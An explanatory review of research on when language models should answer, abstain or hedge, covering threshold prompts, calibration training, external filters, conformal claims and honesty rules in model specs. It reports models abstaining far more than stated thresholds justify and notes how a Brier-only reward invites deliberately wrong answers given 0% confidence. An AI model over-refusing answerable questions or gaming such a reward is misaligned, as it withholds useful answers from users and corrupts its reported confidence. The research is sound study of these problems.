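Moon ran this test in November 2026 on four families of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon used three published checkpoints per family, which are versions of a model from different stages of training. The questions were short and factual, with known answers.

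Each prompt stated the threshold in the words of Kalai and colleagues' open rubric. Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to some prompts. The table shows the average share of questions that the 12 checkpoints declined.

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

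At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than 1 percentage point, when a higher threshold should have increased it. Without the line, abstention fell by more than 5 points as the threshold rose. Other wording changes also had large effects. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the same rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. An instruction to say "I don't know" when the model didn't know the answer, with no threshold, produced 55%.

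A lack of room to decline more questions can't fully explain why abstention rises so little when t goes from 0.5 to 0.9. Models that already decline 93% of questions at t = 0.5 do have little room. But Moon also tested eight larger or different models, and four declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the extra line. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

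Decisions on individual questions were inconsistent too. Without the extra line, the checkpoints declined an average of 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. For the final version of OLMo 3, the figure was 40%. No fixed probability can justify this pattern, although stating a different threshold might conceivably change what a model believes about its answer.

With the extra line, these reversals were rare. A model that declines to answer nearly every question at every threshold is consistent if it assigns nearly all its answers a less than 50% chance of being right. But when Moon made the final OLMo 3 model answer every question and then asked for a percentage, it stated at least 90% confidence in 93% of its answers, so its abstentions and its stated confidence can't both reflect the same probability.

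The models still chose sensibly which questions to answer. With the extra line and t at 0.75, the checkpoints answered 9% of questions on average and got 84% of those right, versus 47% when they had to answer every question. They seem to have had information about which of their answers were likely to be right, but used a cutoff that hardly depended on the number in the prompt.

### Supplying the probability

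In 50 cases, Moon also told a checkpoint the probability that its own earlier answer was right, so it did not have to estimate anything. The prompt showed the answer, this probability and the threshold t, then asked whether to answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the checkpoint should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9.

A model that followed the rule exactly would therefore swing by 100 percentage points between the two thresholds. Moon found an average swing of 3.7 points, after subtracting the change at probabilities where the threshold shouldn't have mattered. A fairly gradual response centered on the right thresholds would have produced a swing of about 22 points.

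The small swing suggests that the models do the comparison itself poorly, but Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average swing rose to 18 points, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 30 to 51. These models can do part of the comparison when no question interferes.

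A model that is good at the comparison won't necessarily use it, either. In a smaller version of the test, the swing was 46 points for Qwen3-14B and 31 for Phi-4. But when these two models answered questions normally, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

Moon tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on short factual questions, and varied the threshold with only one style of rule. Larger models may do better. In three of the families, the larger model responded more when Moon supplied the probability. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 also beat always abstaining at t = 0.75, which none of the 12 small checkpoints did without the extra line.

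### Four phases of testing at Google DeepMind

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion with larger models. They converted 1,000 factual questions to multiple choice, with four options each, and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. They told the models to reply with only the number of an option.

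In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. To measure confidence before abstaining was possible, the team took the probability each model gave its chosen option and corrected it by temperature scaling on a separate set of questions.

In the second phase, GPT-4o had a fifth option, to abstain, and was warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its subject or how easily Wikipedia could supply relevant text. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o's own cutoff, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, was about 77%. Near that cutoff, a 10-point increase in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

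Abstaining was only moderately useful to GPT-4o. Compared with the first phase, the model gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least 1.5 times as bad as a right answer is good. So a model can abstain too often even when its abstentions closely follow its confidence.

The third phase tested whether changing Gemma's confidence changes how often it abstains. The team recorded Gemma's activations on 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence average, then added or subtracted a small amount of the difference while Gemma responded to 500 new questions, a method called activation steering. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low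 confidence and 7.0% with the strongest toward high confidence. Using a statistical analysis, the team attributed about 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence between the answers and the abstention option, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision.

This is good evidence that an internal signal in Gemma drives abstention, but the signal may not be purely confidence in an answer. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the gap between Gemma's probability for its best answer and its probability for option five, the abstention option. The resulting direction may therefore also reflect a tendency to pick or avoid option five regardless of confidence.

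In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to silently estimate the probability that their answer was right, and to abstain if it was below a threshold. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and all four models abstained more as it rose. The table describes the fitted curves for three of the models, using cases where the model was 80% confident. The last column is calculated from each curve's steepness.

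| Model | Threshold at which it abstained half the time | Rise in threshold needed to take abstention from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| A model that follows the rule exactly | 80% | Almost none |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 86 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 46 points |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 109 points |

DeepSeek's halfway point is nearly perfect, but its abstention rate rises so gradually that raising the threshold from 0% to 100% doesn't take it from always answering to always abstaining. When it was 80% confident, the curve puts its abstention rate at about 13% for a threshold of 0% and only 65% for a threshold of 100%. GPT-4o was too cautious. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, but a model following that threshold would never abstain, because the best of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right.

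Abstention also depended on the prompt's wording. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The team generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They also left out a Llama model that had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. These choices were reasonable for studying how abstention works once it occurs, but they make the results a poor guide to how often models will abstain when given an ordinary prompt.

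### Why both studies can be right

The two studies mostly measure different things. A model could answer whenever it is more than 77% confident, whatever threshold the prompt gives. Its confidence would then predict its abstentions perfectly, and steering its confidence up or down would change them, as in the second and third phases. It would still fail Moon's test, because it would answer the same questions when t changed from 0.5 to 0.9. Moon's small models behaved somewhat like this when they could reply "I abstain". They answered questions they were likely to get right, but used nearly the same cutoff at each stated threshold.

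The disagreement is about the fourth phase, where the threshold in the prompt changed the decisions. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, its fitted abstention rate rose from 53% at a threshold of 50% to 80% at a threshold of 90%. A model that followed the rule would go from 0% to 100%. The abstention rates of Moon's checkpoints hardly changed with the threshold.

Several differences could explain the improvement. The models in the fourth phase were 3 to 200 times the size of Moon's main ones. Their prompt included an instruction to estimate a probability and then compare it with the threshold, whereas Moon's stated the rule in two short sentences. Choosing option five on a multiple-choice test is also more natural than refusing to answer a trivia question. Nobody has yet varied these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

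### Stated rewards and penalties

A prompt can state the points for each kind of response and leave the model to work out the confidence threshold. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asks for confidence as a percentage, announces the points and adds principles such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. Usually a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p), which exceeds 0.4 when p is above the threshold of 0.7.

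With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, down from 97%, and 36% of its answers were wrong, down from 53%. Under the announced scoring, however, it averaged about 0.34 points a question, still less than the 0.40 it would have earned by always abstaining. The effect of a simpler instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 0.2%.

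Zong and colleagues then set extreme point values in a prompt that omitted the principles. The table's thresholds follow from the announced points, and its shares answered follow from the paper's error rates.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | When a model should answer | Share GPT-5 mini answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | Above 70% confidence | About 69% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | Above 1.4% | About 75% |
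| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | Above 99.4% | About 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | About 43% |

Multiplying the penalty for a wrong answer by 100 had almost no effect, even though it raised the threshold from 70% to 99.4%. A large reward for abstaining did have an effect, but GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of the questions when even a correct answer earned fewer points than abstaining. The model responded to the reward for abstaining without calculating from the points whether to answer.

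Moon summarizes a similar result from RiskEval, a 2026 test by Wang and colleagues, in which models abstained at nearly the same rate as the stated penalty for errors changed. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, a 2025 study by Wu, Tam and colleagues, found that frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have earned the most points. They chose better when the prompt separated answering the question, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. This fits Moon's finding that models handle the comparison better when no question is attached.

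A user who wants a model to respect a high penalty should therefore not rely on the penalty alone. The user can instead ask for an answer and a probability, then compare the probability with the threshold, so that the model doesn't have to make that comparison correctly.

### Training the decision to answer

Developers could instead train a model to apply the threshold, most obviously by reinforcement learning with a reward that penalizes wrong answers more heavily at higher thresholds. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried this with Qwen3-14B. At threshold t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong answer scored −t and abstaining scored 0, which is the open rubric's scale with t subtracted from every score.

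Training taught Qwen to abstain much more often, but not to follow the stated threshold any better. Before training, it answered 79% of a set of trivia questions and got 43% of those wrong. After the most successful of four training recipes, it answered 28% and got 22% of those wrong. But raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions that the trained models answered by only 2 percentage points, about the same as for models trained with a reward that ignored the threshold.

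One possible reason is the way the reward is calculated. At t = 0.65, a right answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one loses 0.65. At t = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The difference between a right and a wrong answer is 1 point in both cases. In this kind of training, the model produces several replies to a question and learns from how their scores compare. If all the replies are answers, the threshold cancels out, and the model learns only to prefer right answers. The threshold affects what it learns only when some of the replies are abstentions. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this explains their results, which also varied a lot between repeated runs.

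Behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning, which Wu, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, also puts the threshold in the prompt during training. According to Moon, the trained models' decisions were insensitive to the threshold, though applying a threshold to their confidence afterward improved the score. Moon also cites *Honesty over Accuracy*, by Mohamadi, Wang and Li, in which a single model trained on several penalties responded weakly to them. Models trained on one penalty each did better, and at high penalties they beat a threshold applied from outside. Training separate models may suit a product whose stakes are always the same, but a general assistant would need a different model for each kind of question.

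Moon instead trained the final OLMo 3 model to imitate examples of when to answer and when to say "I don't know" at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But at 0.75, even that version did no better than always abstaining.

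What both versions had learned was also tied to the exact form of the prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions they answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 5% or less to more than 90%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which went from scoring worse than constant abstention to scoring better at the unseen threshold of 0.75, although Moon ran that experiment only once.

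### Putting the threshold outside the model

A program, rather than the model, can compare confidence with the threshold t. The model always answers, then assigns a probability, P(True), to its answer being true. The program looks up how often past answers with a similar P(True) were right, treats that frequency as the probability that the new answer is right, and shows the answer only if that probability is above t. Raising t therefore never increases the number of answers shown.

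On the same 500 questions, Moon's version of this filter showed 46% of answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. The filter did clearly better at 0.5, gaining 9 points per 100 questions over always abstaining, compared with 2.5 for the models' own decisions. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of. The filter seems to help mainly by answering more when the penalty for a wrong answer is small, rather than by picking better answers.

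Terven and colleagues improved on a filter of this kind by training a separate component, called a selector, to judge whether Qwen's answers were right. On trivia questions, the selector raised the average share of answers shown from 20% to 31% and lowered the share of shown answers that were wrong from 23% to 14.5%. Training the selector three times took about 2 hours, compared with 24 hours for the 12 runs of reinforcement learning.

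All these filters depend on future answers resembling past ones. The table shows points gained or lost per 100 questions, compared with always abstaining. Moon's figures are for t = 0.75, and Terven and colleagues' are averages over t = 0.65 and t = 0.85.

| Filter | Calibrated on similar questions | Calibrated on a different set |
|---|---|---|
| Moon's filter | +1.2 | −6.6 |
| Terven and colleagues' basic filter | +2.4 | −3.1 |
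| Terven and colleagues' selector | +4.2 | −1.2 |

Every filter gained points on familiar questions and lost them on unfamiliar ones. Moon's filter was calibrated on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested on PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works. At t = 0.75, it showed 29% of the answers. Each should have been at least 75% likely to be right, but the score implies that only about 52% were right. The same P(True) corresponded to a lower chance of being right on the harder questions. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the filter too cautious instead, so it withheld some answers worth showing but still scored higher than always abstaining.

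Grading errors may explain part of the selector's loss. Terven and colleagues' program marked an answer right only if it matched a listed one, and a partial human review found that 40 of the answers marked wrong were correct. After those corrections, the selector lost only 0.4 points per 100 questions on the unfamiliar set, which is too close to zero to call a loss or a gain.

Calibrating a filter also requires enough marked answers. Moon's filter for the final OLMo 3 model scored worse than always abstaining at t = 0.75 when calibrated on 100 marked answers, but better when calibrated on 200. Marking 200 answers takes little work, but they have to come from the kinds of questions users will ask, and for a general assistant that mix keeps changing.

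## How can a language model give probabilities without presenting claims as facts?

A filter can only show or withhold an answer, but a model can reply in other ways when the answer is uncertain. Suppose someone asks when a town's railway station opened. The model gives 1847 a probability of 55%, 1848 30%, the other years of the 1840s 5% in total, and all other dates 10%. The total for the 1840s is therefore 90%. The table shows five replies and whether each would pass an assertion threshold of 0.75.

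| Reply | Example | What a reader learns | Passes 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | "It opened in 1847." | A date, with no warning that it's nearly as likely to be wrong as right | No (55%) |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | Nothing about the date | Makes no claim |
| Hedge | "I think it opened in 1847." | The best guess, and that it could be wrong | The date doesn't, but the reply doesn't state it flatly |
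| Numerical report | "There's a 55% chance it was 1847, a 30% chance it was 1848, and a 90% chance it was in the 1840s." | The best guess, its main rival and how likely each is | Only the decade does |
| Less specific claim | "It opened in the 1840s." | A decade that is very likely right, but not the best guess within it | Yes (90%) |

With a threshold of 0.75, an error loses 3 points. On average, "It opened in 1847" would then lose 0.8 points and "It opened in the 1840s" would gain 0.6. "It opened in 1847 or 1848" is 85% likely to be true, so it also passes the threshold, but it would gain only 0.4 because the scheme gives every true answer the same score, however vague. Many readers would still find the two years more useful than the decade.

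The numerical report suits the widest range of readers, but it helps only if the probabilities are roughly right. Someone at a pub quiz can write down 1847, while someone engraving a plaque can see that they need to visit an archive.

### Training a model to state honest numbers

Later training often makes models overconfident because it rewards right answers and ignores how sure the model was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence, q, and earns

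c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the usual point for a right answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (p − q)².

The model therefore scores best on average when it states p as its confidence. Its expected score is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. In the railway example, the average score is 0.30 for "1847, 55%", 0.10 for "1847, 100%", and 0.09 for "1848, 30%".

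If the reward were the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, whereas an honest "1847, 55%" would lose about 0.25 on average. Adding a point for a right answer removes this incentive to cheat. The extra point wouldn't be enough with the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit. "1847, 55%" would then earn −0.14 on average, which is still worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

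The marking also has to reject vague answers. If "the 1840s" counted as right, the model's expected score for it would be 0.9² = 0.81, and the model would learn to avoid naming a year. Damani and colleagues prevented this on their factual questions by accepting only exact matches with the listed answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often had to guess. The table gives accuracy, followed by calibration error in percentage points.

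| Training | Similar questions | Six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7%, 53 | 53.3%, 40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0%, 37 | 53.9%, 46 |
| The same, with a second model trained to judge its answers | 63.0%, 7 | 53.9%, 24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1%, 3 | 56.2%, 21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than a point. The model's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so it wasn't just stating its average accuracy every time. Telling the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 37 points to 34.

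The method did less well against the second model on math problems, where both had a calibration error of 10 points but the method's AUROC was 0.67 and the second model's was 0.78. The 21-point error on unfamiliar tests is also large, because a model that far off could state 75% and be right about half the time. On such tests the model could also give different answers on successive attempts, each with high confidence, and someone who asked only once would not notice.

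### Judging a passage by what readers conclude

A model can give a single probability for a date, but a paragraph about the station's history might contain a dozen claims, some hedged with words like "probably". Band, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed judging such text by the forecasts readers make after reading it, in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. A model is linguistically calibrated for a group of readers if, for example, the answers they feel 80% sure of after reading its text are right about 80% of the time.

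Llama 2 7B has been trained to state how confident it is in its claims. The model first generated many paragraphs on one topic. A stronger model then merged these into a single paragraph, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. If 55 of 100 paragraphs said a building opened in 1847, the merged one might include "I'm about 55% sure it opened in 1847." Llama then learned to write merged paragraphs directly.

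The second step was reinforcement learning with a simulated reader. The reader sees the paragraph and a question such as "When did the station open?", and gives a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. If the station opened in 1848, a paragraph that leads the reader to give that year 30% gets a reward of −1.2. A paragraph that states 1847 as fact might lead the reader to give 1848 only 1%, for a reward of −4.6. The logarithmic score is safe here because the question is fixed, so the model can't increase its reward by selecting a wrong answer to be scored on.

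Band and colleagues had human readers make forecasts from these paragraphs, ignoring what they already knew. Their forecasts were much better calibrated than forecasts made from the paragraphs of a model trained only to be accurate, and at least about as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions. It also carried over to biographies, which the model had not been trained to write, although some of the gain in accuracy came from making less precise claims.

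A language model's biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne shows how hedged text can still mislead. The model gave 75% confidence that Byrne had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. He was born in South Africa, so a reader would have learned that the birthplace was doubtful but would have had only two wrong answers to choose from.

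### Being less specific in order to be right

"It opened in the 1840s" needs no hedge, because the claim is already vague enough to allow for the uncertainty. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) automated this kind of reply. They sampled 100 answers to each question from a small Llama 3 model and grouped them by meaning. They started with the most common group, then added others, beginning with those closest in meaning. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. GPT-4o then wrote a claim that covered the groups included so far and excluded the rest.

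In the railway example, 55 of the 100 samples might say 1847, 30 might say 1848 and 5 might name other years in the 1840s. A claim that has to cover 80 samples could be "It opened in 1847 or 1848", and one that has to cover 90 could be "It opened in the 1840s". But covering 90% of a model's answers doesn't make a claim 90% likely to be true, because the model may repeat the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues therefore used questions with known answers to find how many samples a claim must cover to be right often enough. They tested each possible number and kept those whose true error rate, judging by the marked answers, was unlikely to be above the limit.

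This procedure comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to guarantee how often a prediction will be right. With a high probability chosen in advance, claims written at the selected setting will have an average error rate below the limit. This guarantee covers the average over questions like those used for calibration, not each claim. A method with 75% accuracy overall could be right 95% of the time on easy questions and 55% on an equal number of hard ones, so a user who asks only hard questions would get 55% accuracy. The guarantee also doesn't apply to questions unlike those used for calibration, a weakness it shares with filters that show or withhold answers.

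The guarantee held on new questions from SimpleQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Accuracy was close to the guaranteed minimum, so the claims weren't much vaguer than they had to be. Simply prompting the Llama model to be less specific worked badly, because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" regardless of the level of certainty specified in the prompt.

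A claim can still be too vague. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims for a requested level of confidence. The model did not change the founding date of the United States at any level shown. But it rewrote a claim that a man called Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994 to say that he was born in 1994, and then that his birthday was "not a typical or common birthdate". The last version is probably true but nearly useless. Even a well-chosen vague claim leaves out the best guess, so "In the 1840s, most likely 1847" serves most readers better than either half alone.

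### Does the wording match the model's own confidence?

These methods all need special training or extra computation, while an ordinary assistant picks a phrase to express its confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want that phrase to be faithful, meaning that it matches how consistently the model would give the same answer if asked again. They argue that faithfulness is an easier goal than accuracy, because a model can detect its own inconsistency without knowing the truth.

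Most models don't yet meet this goal. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) allowed that a model might use hedges consistently but differently from people. If a model always used "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, its users could learn to read it that way. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedged sentence, they sampled more replies to the same question and counted how many contradicted it. They averaged the results for each hedge.

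The meaning of a hedge depended on the task. GPT-5's average confidence when it used a hedge on one set of questions differed from its confidence in individual sentences with that hedge by 11 percentage points on similar questions and by 26 on other sets. The differences were smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 8 and 12 points, partly because it had nearly the same confidence whichever hedge it used, which left little room for a hedge's meaning to change.

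Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly stable order across tasks, but this was often because unhedged sentences kept the same place in the ranking. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but often little from its choice between "probably" and "possibly".

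Language models' habit of stating uncertain claims as facts may come partly from the text they learn to imitate. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models trained only to predict text. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia, which rarely hedges, expressed uncertainty in at most 0.7% of their replies, even when writing about time machines. No model hedged significantly more on unfamiliar topics, although its token probabilities showed that text on those topics was harder for it to predict. These models are far weaker than current assistants and lack their later training, so the result shows where the habit may start but not how assistants behave now.

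Training can help a model's stated uncertainty match its actual uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) taught a model to do this on three sets of questions. Faithfulness scores were 0.76 to 0.78 when the model expressed uncertainty in words within its answers and 0.78 to 0.81 when it gave numbers. If words and numbers are about equally hard to learn, a developer can choose whichever its users understand better, or let them choose.

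Faithful wording can still be inaccurate. If all 100 samples say 1847 and the station opened in 1852, "I'm sure it was 1847" is faithful but false. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and think that only more knowledge can fix them. The plaque engraver wants to know how likely the date is to be right, so faithful wording helps them only to the extent that the model's consistency predicts its accuracy.

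### How readers judge what a model tells them

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well models convey their confidence to people. The 301 participants read answers and explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

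Readers given ordinary explanations were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing, while the models' probabilities reached about 0.75 to 0.78. Readers were also less well calibrated, mainly because they trusted the answers too much in the case of the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations in three lengths and with three levels of certainty. Readers' trust rose as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence giving the answer and the level of certainty. Readers may therefore be better able to judge how far to trust an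 answer when it comes without a long explanation.

The team then kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed, so wording that tracks confidence helps readers. This was a simulation based on existing judgments, and the three models are now old, but the wording had a strong effect for all of them.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgment but didn't make their answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers, and they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning helps the plaque engraver, who can check an archive, but not a quiz player who knows nothing about the station.

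Readers may also want to know why a model is unsure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a bare number is hard to act on because it doesn't identify the source of the uncertainty. It cites a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which people found explanations of a model's uncertainty more helpful than just a verdict and a number. If the engraver reads "55%, because the town's newspaper and the railway's records disagree," he or she knows which documents to check. However, people's ratings of helpfulness don't show that they made better decisions, and a model could invent the reason as easily as the date.

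### The cost of hedging everything

The main argument for hedging is that it keeps all the right answers, many of which abstaining would withhold, and still warns readers about the doubtful ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers, which leaves 36 of the 75 it would get right out of 100 questions. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28% of them. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC is at least 0.95, and they know of no method that achieves this on similar questions.

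Yona and colleagues go further and define a hallucination as a confident error, so a suitably hedged error doesn't count. This is reasonable for assessing a model's honesty, but the definition doesn't make the answer more useful. A reader who acts on "probably 1847" will still be wrong 45% of the time.

If a model hedged every answer, readers couldn't use its hedges to tell which answers were less certain. They would see the same "I think" in "I think it opened in 1847" and "I think Paris is the capital of France", and would either distrust both claims or learn to ignore the hedge.

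Another objection is that people like decisive answers and may mistake constant hedging for incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can hedge only the details it is unsure of, such as one date or one line of code, and write the rest plainly. This would also keep hedges informative, since readers learn little from a hedge when every claim has one.

Deciding what to flag is harder in a long answer because every claim can be likely while the answer as a whole probably contains an error. This is known as the preface paradox. If a history of the station contains 30 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are right is about 21%, and on average 1.5 are wrong. Errors are often linked, though. If the opening date is wrong, so is the claim that the station opened two years before the town hall. When errors are linked, more histories have none, but the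 rest contain more errors on average.

A single note such as "One or two of these details are probably wrong, most likely the dates" would be more useful than a hedge on each of the 30 sentences, which would be tiresome and make all the claims look equally doubtful. Someone who needs the whole history to be right would know from the note that they have to check it, and where to begin. *U-Lens* (2026), which studies tools for readers of long answers, points out that even when a model marks the uncertain parts, readers with limited time still have to work out which ones matter for their task and what to do about them. For example, a "probably" beside the opening date matters a great deal to the engraver but very little to someone who only wants to know who designed the building.

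### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the February 2025 version lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, a lower level of authority than it gives "Do not lie" and the rule to avoid factual errors. The Spec still included defaults on honesty and factuality in March 2026, according to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which describes OpenAI's tests of whether its models follow the document.

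The levels matter because instructions can conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A developer building a quiz game could reasonably want one-word answers without hedges. A guideline allows for that, but the rule against lying is harder to override.

According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document plays a direct part in training Anthropic's Claude models. Its standards of honesty, as summarized by Hugo Bowne-Anderson, include being truthful, being calibrated and avoiding "epistemic cowardice" (giving vague answers to avoid taking a position). The constitution also covers "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or another character, the examples Mowshowitz gives in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical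 Framework*. If a user asks Claude to argue that the station opened in 1848, Claude can do so without committing itself to that date.

In its constitution, Anthropic also says it wants Claude to avoid unnecessary caveats and "wishy-washy" responses when caution isn't needed. A model can avoid these and still express uncertainty by answering "Probably 1847, possibly 1848." If it answered "Historical dates can be uncertain, so please consult an expert," it would add a caveat without conveying how sure it is.

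Terms like "calibrated" and "express uncertainty" don't specify how sure a model must be before it states a claim without hedging, so the model still has to judge how bad an error would be. A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behavior. OpenAI added the guideline on uncertainty before releasing GPT-5, but Liu and Cohan still found that GPT-5's hedges meant different things on different tasks.

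### Does a language model assert anything?

Rules about honesty treat a model as a speaker, but philosophers disagree about whether it can assert anything. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs have the function of continuing text, whether or not the result is true. Training for correctness may give them a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think that people still can't sanction the model.

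Accounts of assertion that require sanctions do so because assertion is a social practice with rules. A friend who keeps giving out wrong dates loses people's trust, which gives the friend a reason to be careful. Users also complain about models, and developers retrain models in response, but a complaint has no lasting effect on a model unless the developer decides to act on it. So if users have sanctioned anyone, they have sanctioned the developer.

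Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. When an assertion succeeds, a speaker passes on knowledge by cooperating with the listener. Cooperation requires what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. People who benefit from this respect in a joint project owe it in return, since otherwise they would be free riding. So if language models had this respect for their users, the users would owe it to them. Almotahari argues that nobody owes it to present-day models, so the models don't have it and can't cooperate or assert.

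Many philosophers disagree about whether a computer can make assertions. Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, compare an airport announcement by a member of staff with the same announcement by a computer. Travelers learn the gate in the same way from both, so if one is an assertion, it is hard to see why the other isn't. Almotahari answers that a computer may inform people only as a reliable clock does, without vouching for what they learn from it.

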